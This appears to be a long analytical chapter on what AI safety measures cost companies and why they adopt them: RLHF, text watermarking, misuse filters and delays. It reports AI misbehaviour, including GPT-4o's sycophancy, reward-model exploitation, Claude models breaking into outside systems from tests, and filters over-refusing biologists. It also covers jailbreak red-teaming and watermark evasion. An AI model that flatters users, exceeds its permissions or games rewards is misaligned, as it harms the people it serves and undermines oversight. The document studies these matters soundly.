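Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If two tests rank five models the same except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped, $\sum d_i^2$ is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8, or 80%.

Two of the tests measured preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. Each test's correlation with the amount of computing used in training was almost the same as its correlation with general ability. Pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the preference tests overlapped with general ability about as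 much as ability tests overlap with each other.

This study cannot show what RLHF contributed, because it compared only finished chat models. OpenAI had compared models with and without RLHF, and people preferred the smaller model trained with it to one with more than a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF therefore adds something beyond general ability. But a developer can also raise its preference scores by training a bigger model, without doing anything about safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found a similar problem across the field, where safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain.

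We can't tell from how quickly companies adopted RLHF whether they were motivated by sales or safety. A company that cared only about sales would have adopted it because customers strongly preferred the results and it used less than 2% of the computing needed for the original training. One that cared only about safety would probably have adopted it too, because it made answers more accurate and provided a way to teach refusals.

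### When users preferred a worse model

In April 2025, human feedback made a product less safe. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had trained a ChatGPT update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off,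 but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Earlier work had given some warning. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT had offered several theories instead of rejecting the idea. Bai and colleagues had shown that training a chatbot too much against a reward model stops producing real improvement. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot to score well on only one of them. Both reward models gave the chatbot similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used to train it scored it higher than the other did, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting that model's errors.

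GPT-4o's flattery was a harder problem, because users may have sincerely liked the answers they gave a thumbs-up. People can enjoy an answer and still be worse off for it. Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people don't necessarily want. Predicting what users click on, even perfectly, would not solve that problem.

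Commercial pressure helped produce the flattering model, because OpenAI wanted to please users, but it also gave the company a reason to withdraw the model quickly once the public ridiculed it. The flattery was easy to spot, and users posted examples within hours. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at noticing a user in crisis, training on thumbs-up ratings might have reinforced that flaw for months.

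### How far alignment training carries over

InstructGPT was trained almost entirely on English requests, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a promising sign that alignment training would carry over to situations that nobody had supervised. But their examples showed this only for following instructions, which is the commercially valuable part of the training.

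Safety training for reasoning models has generalized less well. Sun and colleagues, who developed SAVeR², argue that existing methods leave models vulnerable to harmful requests unlike those in the training data. A model can also give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method gave a safe answer 93.5% of the time, but its reasoning met the test's standard only 45.4% of the time. With SAVeR², the figures were 98.9% and 77.9%.

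Customers can easily tell whether a chatbot follows instructions in French, but not how it would behave in situations its developer never tested. They are therefore unlikely to reward a company for making the chatbot behave well in those situations.

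## Watermarks in AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a chatbot's choice of words that lets someone with a secret key estimate whether the chatbot wrote a passage. Teachers and editors may want to know where a text came from, but the watermark does not improve the product for the person who asked for the text, who may prefer that nobody can tell a chatbot wrote it. By 2024, OpenAI and Google each had a working text watermark that cost very little to run. Google put its watermark into its chatbot, Gemini, while OpenAI withheld its own until after a European law took effect in 2026.

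### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token a probability, then uses a random number to pick the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where the choice would hardly matter to readers. A watermark uses a secret key to steer choices like this one.

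*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple method. The key and the preceding words determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, with a new split for each token. The program then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the model's score for every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability of $p$, they now have

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}$$

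With $\delta = 0.62$, a 50% chance of choosing a green token rises to 65%. But if a red token has a 99% probability, the chance of choosing green rises only from 1% to 1.8%. Text with one right answer, such as a sum or much computer code, therefore carries very little of the watermark.

A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. Suppose a text has 200 words, each a single token. Without a watermark, about 100 should be green, but the detector finds 130. The standard score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, compares the excess with the spread one would expect by chance:

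$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} = \frac{130-100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.24$$

Here $G$ is the number of green words, $T$ is the total number of words and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A detector that flags every text scoring above 4 would flag this one, and it would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 texts without the watermark. A 50-word text that is also 65% green words scores only 2.12, and about 1 in 60 texts without the watermark would score that high by chance. At 65%, a text needs about 178 words to reach 4.

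Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes how words are randomly drawn instead of raising their scores. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method as a tournament. In the simplest case, the program draws two candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens give each possible word a value of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" has a 1, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. Other keys would favour "overcast", and each word's chance is still 50% when averaged over all keys. The full method runs several rounds. The detector averages the values over the whole text, and the result is about one half without a watermark and higher with one.

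### What a watermark cannot show

A detector finds only the watermark whose key it has, so text without a detected watermark may come from a person or from another company's model. When the detector does find the watermark, the model may have written the text or only reworked it. Anthropic says that a translation by its model Claude carries the watermark, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. Still, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies using Claude to clean up a press release could end up with an AI signature on it.

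*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the detection rates OpenAI published for its current watermark, textGrain. When OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

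At that setting, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 1,000. A stricter setting would flag fewer honest students but miss more AI-written essays. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) add in *Watermarking* that no text watermark can withstand every determined attempt to remove it. A watermark is therefore more likely to catch a careless student than an organised disinformation campaign, which limits how much safety it can provide.

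### Google's decision and OpenAI's

Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing the watermark to Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) cited the growing risk that people would cause accidental or deliberate harm with AI tools. In October, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* on a live test covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which some users received watermarked answers. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for ordinary answers. People who compared the two kinds side by side saw no difference in quality either. Nature Asia's summary of the paper adds that the watermark needed hardly any extra computing. Google DeepMind also developed a mode that makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers quality.

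Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the live test itself and published only overall results. They tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers used to generate the text. On programming tasks, one model's share of correct answers fell by three percentage points and the other's did not measurably change, but the detector did little better than chance at detecting the watermark in code. Google's result therefore seems believable for prose, and code probably loses little because it carries so little of the watermark.

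OpenAI had also found that its watermark did not reduce the quality of ChatGPT's writing, according to the technology site BGR. But in August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had not released it. OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years and had had the technology ready for about one, according to The Decoder's (2024) summary of that report. Internal documents called the watermark "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal. That is far better than textGrain's published rates, though the two figures may come from different methods and lengths of text.

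The *Journal*, as quoted by Willison (2024), also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. It said its watermark resisted simple paraphrasing but could be defeated by more thorough methods. It also worried about stigmatising AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, as TechSpot reported. Anthropic's watermark makes this concern seem serious to me, because someone who writes in Spanish and asks Claude for an English version gets a text full of Claude's words. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has published error rates for different groups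 of users. But Google watermarked Gemini's text even though the same concern applies to it.

The alignment tax, measured by test scores, was close to zero at both companies, but OpenAI's survey suggested that watermarking would lose it users. Google looked at how people rated answers when they presumably didn't know which ones had a watermark. OpenAI asked people what they would do if they knew about the watermark, so its survey recorded only intentions.

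The survey question also assumed that a rival had no watermark. A company that adopts a watermark alone risks losing customers to competitors, while a rule that binds everyone removes much of that risk. This could explain why OpenAI expected a watermark to hurt its business when it did little harm to Google's. Google may also have expected similar losses and accepted them, but we can't tell without a comparable survey of Gemini users. By the time of the *Journal*'s report, at least one major rival had a text watermark, yet OpenAI waited another two years.

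### The marking laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces so that machines can recognise them as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for systems already on the market. The EU had postponed other parts of the act for longer. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the rules for most high-risk systems now start in December 2027. Companies have to mark output only as well as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art.

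A company that breaks the marking rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the rule exempts tools that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the user's input. It adds that in October Poland became the first member state to set up an enforcement office, and that common technical standards for marking were still unfinished in December.

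Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet the requirement. The European Commission published the final version in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). By August about 190 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026. The act doesn't cover text, so an American company whose chatbot produces only text has no reason under this law to add a watermark.

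### What companies did once the law applied

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new models would watermark all their text using a version of SynthID-Text, and said it was doing so to comply with the EU law. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. In October OpenAI announced a narrower plan to add the textGrain watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers building on its models could turn the watermark on anywhere, but it was off by default.

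Google added text watermarks two years before the law required them, but Anthropic and OpenAI did so only once the mandate applied. Similarly, American carmakers fitted dual master cylinders to every car only when a federal standard was on its way. OpenAI limited the default to the EU, which suggests that it still saw a drawback to watermarking text elsewhere, even with Google and Anthropic doing it. OpenAI explained that starting in one region would give it room to learn. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

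OpenAI's reluctance to use watermarks was specific to text, which it said people could easily rewrite or translate. In May 2026, before the EU deadline, it began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT and let the public check images and audio for OpenAI's marks.

The reaction to Anthropic's announcement gave some support to OpenAI's old survey. Thousands of people argued about it online, and the business press reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. A program advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to giving up any clarity or quality for hidden clues.

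None of this shows how many customers Anthropic lost. Google had used the same basic method since 2024 with much less public attention, so the commercial cost may depend largely on whether users hear about the watermark and what they think it does. Some users feared that it identified them. The published method stores nothing about the user, but Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could secretly give each customer a different key, and no outside test could rule that out.

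Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company complies. Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking models to write a long number and then name one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice of fruit depend on the digits just before it. Ten early versions of the test detected no watermark in a model that Anthropic said had one.

A redesigned test gave better evidence. In September, before Anthropic listed its model Sonnet 5 as watermarked, the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 12 percentage points depending on the last digit. In November, after the listing, the same prompts produced a difference of 47 points. The size alone is weak evidence, because an open model without a watermark had shown a difference of 59 points, but the change in Sonnet 5 is hard to explain without a watermark. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had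 also added to the list, showed no clear change.

A detector with the key would be a more direct way to check for a watermark. Anthropic had promised a public one in August, but Desyatirikov could not get access to it. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Most teachers and editors therefore have no way to check for either company's watermark.

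## Filters against dangerous misuse of AI models

A misuse filter is a separate model that checks the requests sent to an AI model and the answers it gives, and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers use these filters mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike a watermark, which leaves the answer as useful as before, a filter sometimes prevents a paying customer from getting an answer. Even so, Anthropic put its filters into a product in May 2025, four months after publishing the method, whereas RLHF took nearly five years to get from its first paper to a product.

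### Who pays for a filter and who benefits

Training teaches models to refuse most dangerous requests, but some people write prompts, called *jailbreaks*, that get past this training. A filter adds a second line of defence, but it uses computing power on every request, blocks some harmless requests, and can delay answers if users have to wait for the check.

Like the refusals that models learn in training, these filters give the paying customer almost no benefit. Suppose a pharmacist subscribes to a chatbot whose filter stops a stranger from getting help with a nerve agent. The filter makes the pharmacist very slightly safer, but it does the same for everyone else, including people who use a rival's chatbot or none at all. The pharmacist would keep that safety after switching to a rival without a filter. If the stranger can switch too, much of the safety gain disappears, and a pharmacist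 who stays is still paying for the filter.

A misuse filter is about as close as a real product gets to a safety fix that adds expense without improving the product. Even dual master cylinders protected the people who bought the car. The filter's alignment tax in test scores can still be near zero, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Anthropic's first filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one filter for requests and another for answers. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and blocked content, and the researchers translated and reworded them for variety, then trained the filters on the results.

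After each token the chatbot writes, the answer filter estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if that chance passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for the filter to check a finished answer.

The researchers tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to try to break the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten of their weapons questions. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it very hard for Anthropic to sell.

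The second version was meant for practical use and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, the model refused 14% of the attempts without filters and more than 95% with them. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That rise in refusals amounts to only about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points. When the same method covered all four kinds of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.7%.

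People had spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that was too strict to sell, but the practical version had been tested only with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a participant in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

### How the cost fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the request filter and the answer filter with one that reads both together. It caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing. They then put a cheaper check in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

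$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In their first two-stage system, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $f$ was about 10%, so $C \approx 0.43\,c_2$. In the final system, the first check was a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing. They estimate that a probe on one open model would need roughly 20,000 times less computing per token than even a small separate filter. With $c_1$ close to zero and $f$ at 5.5%, $C$ falls to $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of its previous value, which matches the reduction they report.

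| System | Computing, compared with earlier filters | Serious failures per million attack attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both sides | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper filter first | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of live traffic in December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the earlier filters in this comparison already refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop came from changes other than the new design. The final system refused a slightly larger share of requests than the two before it.

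The evidence that the final system stops more attacks is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious failure. If it were no better than the version that first runs a filter that uses less compute, testers would find 1.7 failures on average, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were no better than the earlier filters, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing, though experts outside the bounty programme had, with substantial effort, found some for the previous version.

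The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. For a service that spends $1 billion a year on running models, the overhead would fall from about $237 million to $10 million. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. These sums exclude the cost of developing the filters and the loss of customers who leave because of refusals.

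### Which developers use them

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, require stronger protections once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, or if the company can't yet show that the model is well short of them. Anthropic first applied these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said this was a precaution because it had not determined whether the model needed them. The company also runs more powerful filters afterwards to look for attacks that got through, and it exempts some users from blocking. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 has a probe on every request.

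OpenAI had a similar two-stage system by 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast filter decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, examines those that do. *Exstill* (2026) adds that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks separately so that they do not delay the answer, but if a check finishes after the answer has gone out, the company can only act against the user's account.

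Google DeepMind has also described how it screens live traffic. These three companies' descriptions are not enough to calculate an adoption time, and they do not cover xAI, Meta or the main Chinese developers. Those other companies' practices matter because someone refused by one service may try another. A developer that lets people download its model also can't filter every user's requests, since other people run the model on their own computers.

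### When the filter blocked too much

The refusal rate depends on how much a company decides to block. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model in June 2026, came with filters for cybersecurity and biology. When a filter was triggered, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set the filters conservatively to release the model safely and quickly.

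The filters affected biologists far more than the average user. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filters caught almost all biology questions at launch. Some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task. Anthropic said the filters were strict because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some biology tasks and, in the company's own tests, could have significantly helped someone trying to make a biological weapon.

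Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut the biology filter's interventions by about 85%. The company had rewritten the filter's constitution to allow everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, while still blocking areas such as virology. In September it released new models that also had fewer cybersecurity interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

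That is only one person's account, but it suggests that false alarms can cost a company more than the computing needed to run the filters. False alarms mainly affect particular professions, so a refusal rate that is tiny across all traffic can still make the product useless to a virologist. Anthropic reduced them within about two months. Better filters made that possible, and lost business gave the company a reason to hurry.

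### The hold on new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a potentially more expensive step. The company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

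The hold is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining that Amodei announced in the same essay. The hold ends when Anthropic decides the filters are good enough, not on a set date. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to the models already on sale.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much the pause cost Anthropic. The company had released new models in September, October and on November 9, three weeks before the essay. The pause may have begun after that and still been short when Amodei disclosed it, or it may have delayed some of those releases. Either way, a company that postpones a launch gives up revenue from a finished product, which is a bigger sacrifice than using 1% more computing.

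### Why a company would pay for this

Anthropic started using the filters in May 2025 and published the much cheaper design in January 2026, so falling cost does not explain why it started. Paying for filters on every request probably gave it a reason to look for savings, and the savings made it easier to extend filters to more models.

Anthropic's own policy created a commercial reward for good filters. The company can sell a model with dangerous capabilities only with stronger protections, so a good filter lets it sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back. ETOPS similarly rewarded reliable engines by opening ocean routes to twin-engine planes that had them. But airlines could not change the ETOPS rules, which the FAA set, whereas Anthropic can loosen its own policy. The reward explains why Anthropic works hard on its filters, but not why it adopted the policy.

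Fear of liability could be part of the answer. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because companies' incentives don't match society's. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a filter would prevent a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would save society $100 million a year on average. If the company could pay at most $100 billion in damages, the filter would save it only $10 million a year. For the $1 billion service in the example, that just covers a filter with 1% overhead and falls far short of covering one with 24%. With these invented numbers, liability alone would not have justified the first filters.

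Regulation explains the recent hold better than it explains the filters of 2025. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI had been a major issue in the American midterm elections and calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei was asking for legislation himself, and holding back models made his case more credible. It could also help persuade lawmakers that companies like his already behave responsibly.

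A reputation for safety can attract staff as well as customers. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, he says. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite safety partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much safety matters to recruits. A rival that made this mistake could still install filters, but it might stop paying for them if it realized its mistake.

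Investors did not seem to mind the hold. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening after Amodei published the essay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is weak evidence about filters in particular, since the essay also covered the training delay and proposals for new laws. Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation, because several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months and a coalition had publicly declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

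Genuine concern about misuse best fits Anthropic's early decisions. The company accepted the cost of filtering before the cheaper design existed and before it knew that Opus 4 needed the protection. The danger may not be entirely hypothetical. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company said in September 2026 it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons.

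A company that cared only about its survival might have done much the same, because it could hardly recover from news that its chatbot had helped someone build such a weapon. The two motives would lead to different choices only where nobody could trace the harm back to the company. Even so, customer demand explains very little here, although it could explain the spread of RLHF by itself. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's motives are harder to judge, because a company that installs filters after a rival has done so may just want to avoid looking careless.

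## Delayed training, model security and other promises by AI companies

Engineers cut the computing needed for Anthropic's misuse filters from nearly 24% of the cost of running a model to about 1%, but they can't shorten a six-week delay in training. Several other safety measures also have drawbacks that are hard to reduce. Strict protection against theft slows down a company's own researchers, outside auditors need to see its secrets, and a company that gives up a risky test loses whatever it would have learned from it. AI companies have promised all of these measures, mostly without being legally required to. Some of the promises also earned trust or helped to hold off regulation, so not all of them were purely a burden to the companies. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises.

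### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and mark AI-made images and audio, but not text.

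*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

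The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-made images and audio (only the 8 companies that make them) | 84% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
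| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with the government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

Every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage. The low scores are mostly for things customers would not notice. This pattern suggests that companies keep the promises that benefit them commercially, but the scoring method alone could produce much the same pattern. Reporting a model's abilities is necessarily public, but a company can protect a model or brief an official without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

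Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse.

The study also could not measure whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, part of the score reflects ordinary business practice, much as the first ETOPS limit largely rewarded reliability that engine makers had already achieved.

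### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without its misuse filters and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The thief also gets for free a model that was expensive to train, so companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights. This makes weight security partly a bundled fix. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so a company that considered only its own losses would spend too little to prevent theft.

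Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The 22.9% can't be right. The 16 companies were scored on three questions, so together they could earn 48 points. Eleven companies earned none and no company earned all three, so the other five earned at most 10 points, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. If the remaining two companies earned one each, the total is 8 points, or 17%.

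Even 17% is surprisingly low for something that protects a company's most valuable property. The score is probably low partly because companies keep their defences secret, since a detailed description would help a thief. Some companies also had little to protect, because several mostly used other companies' models and Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models. The score is therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of how hard their models were to steal.

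Anthropic was the only company with published evidence of a programme against threats from its own staff. But in May 2025, shortly before it first applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, it narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. By late 2026 it had decided that its security was not good enough for its next model, although it had one of the three highest scores for weight security.

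### Tests without the live internet

Developers sometimes let a model use the real internet during a test because it then behaves more as it would for a customer, but the model can also do real damage. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, by September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

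The suspension protects the owners of those websites, who never agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic loses information, because the imitation websites its engineers can build lack many of the surprises of the real internet, and a model may act differently if it recognises them as fake. The suspension could also reduce safety in one respect, because a fault that a live test would have exposed might first appear while the model is working for a customer.

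Anthropic also had selfish reasons to stop testing on the live internet. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and bad publicity a few weeks before the company went public. It had little to lose by acting alone, since rivals that continued would learn somewhat more about their models but would not directly win customers by doing so.

### A six-week delay in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text before its developer teaches it how to behave. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson reports that the company might wait longer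 if it was not satisfied by January.

This delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, unlike the hold on releasing finished models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas. Separately, it limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. That kind of delay means a company's researchers get less help from the model, though customers never see the delay.

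Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company that is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

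Both can be right, because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their training methods and use the computers meant for pretraining for other work. A model that starts training in January may therefore be better than the one that would have started in November. If so, Anthropic gave up far less than six weeks of progress, and the delay is weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety. But Anthropic wanted the delay to improve security, which the estimate of two to three days does not measure. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow AI down at all.

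Lifland expects more from another step that Amodei announced. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Unlike a late start to a single training run, this delay recurs with every new model that would speed up work on the next. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14 days for as long as AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

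Outsiders have no easy way to check the delay in pretraining. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to later stages of training, which would make the pause part of the normal cycle. Another reader replied that an employee would expose this. An employee probably would report a lie, but might not object if the company had described a gap in its schedule as a pause.

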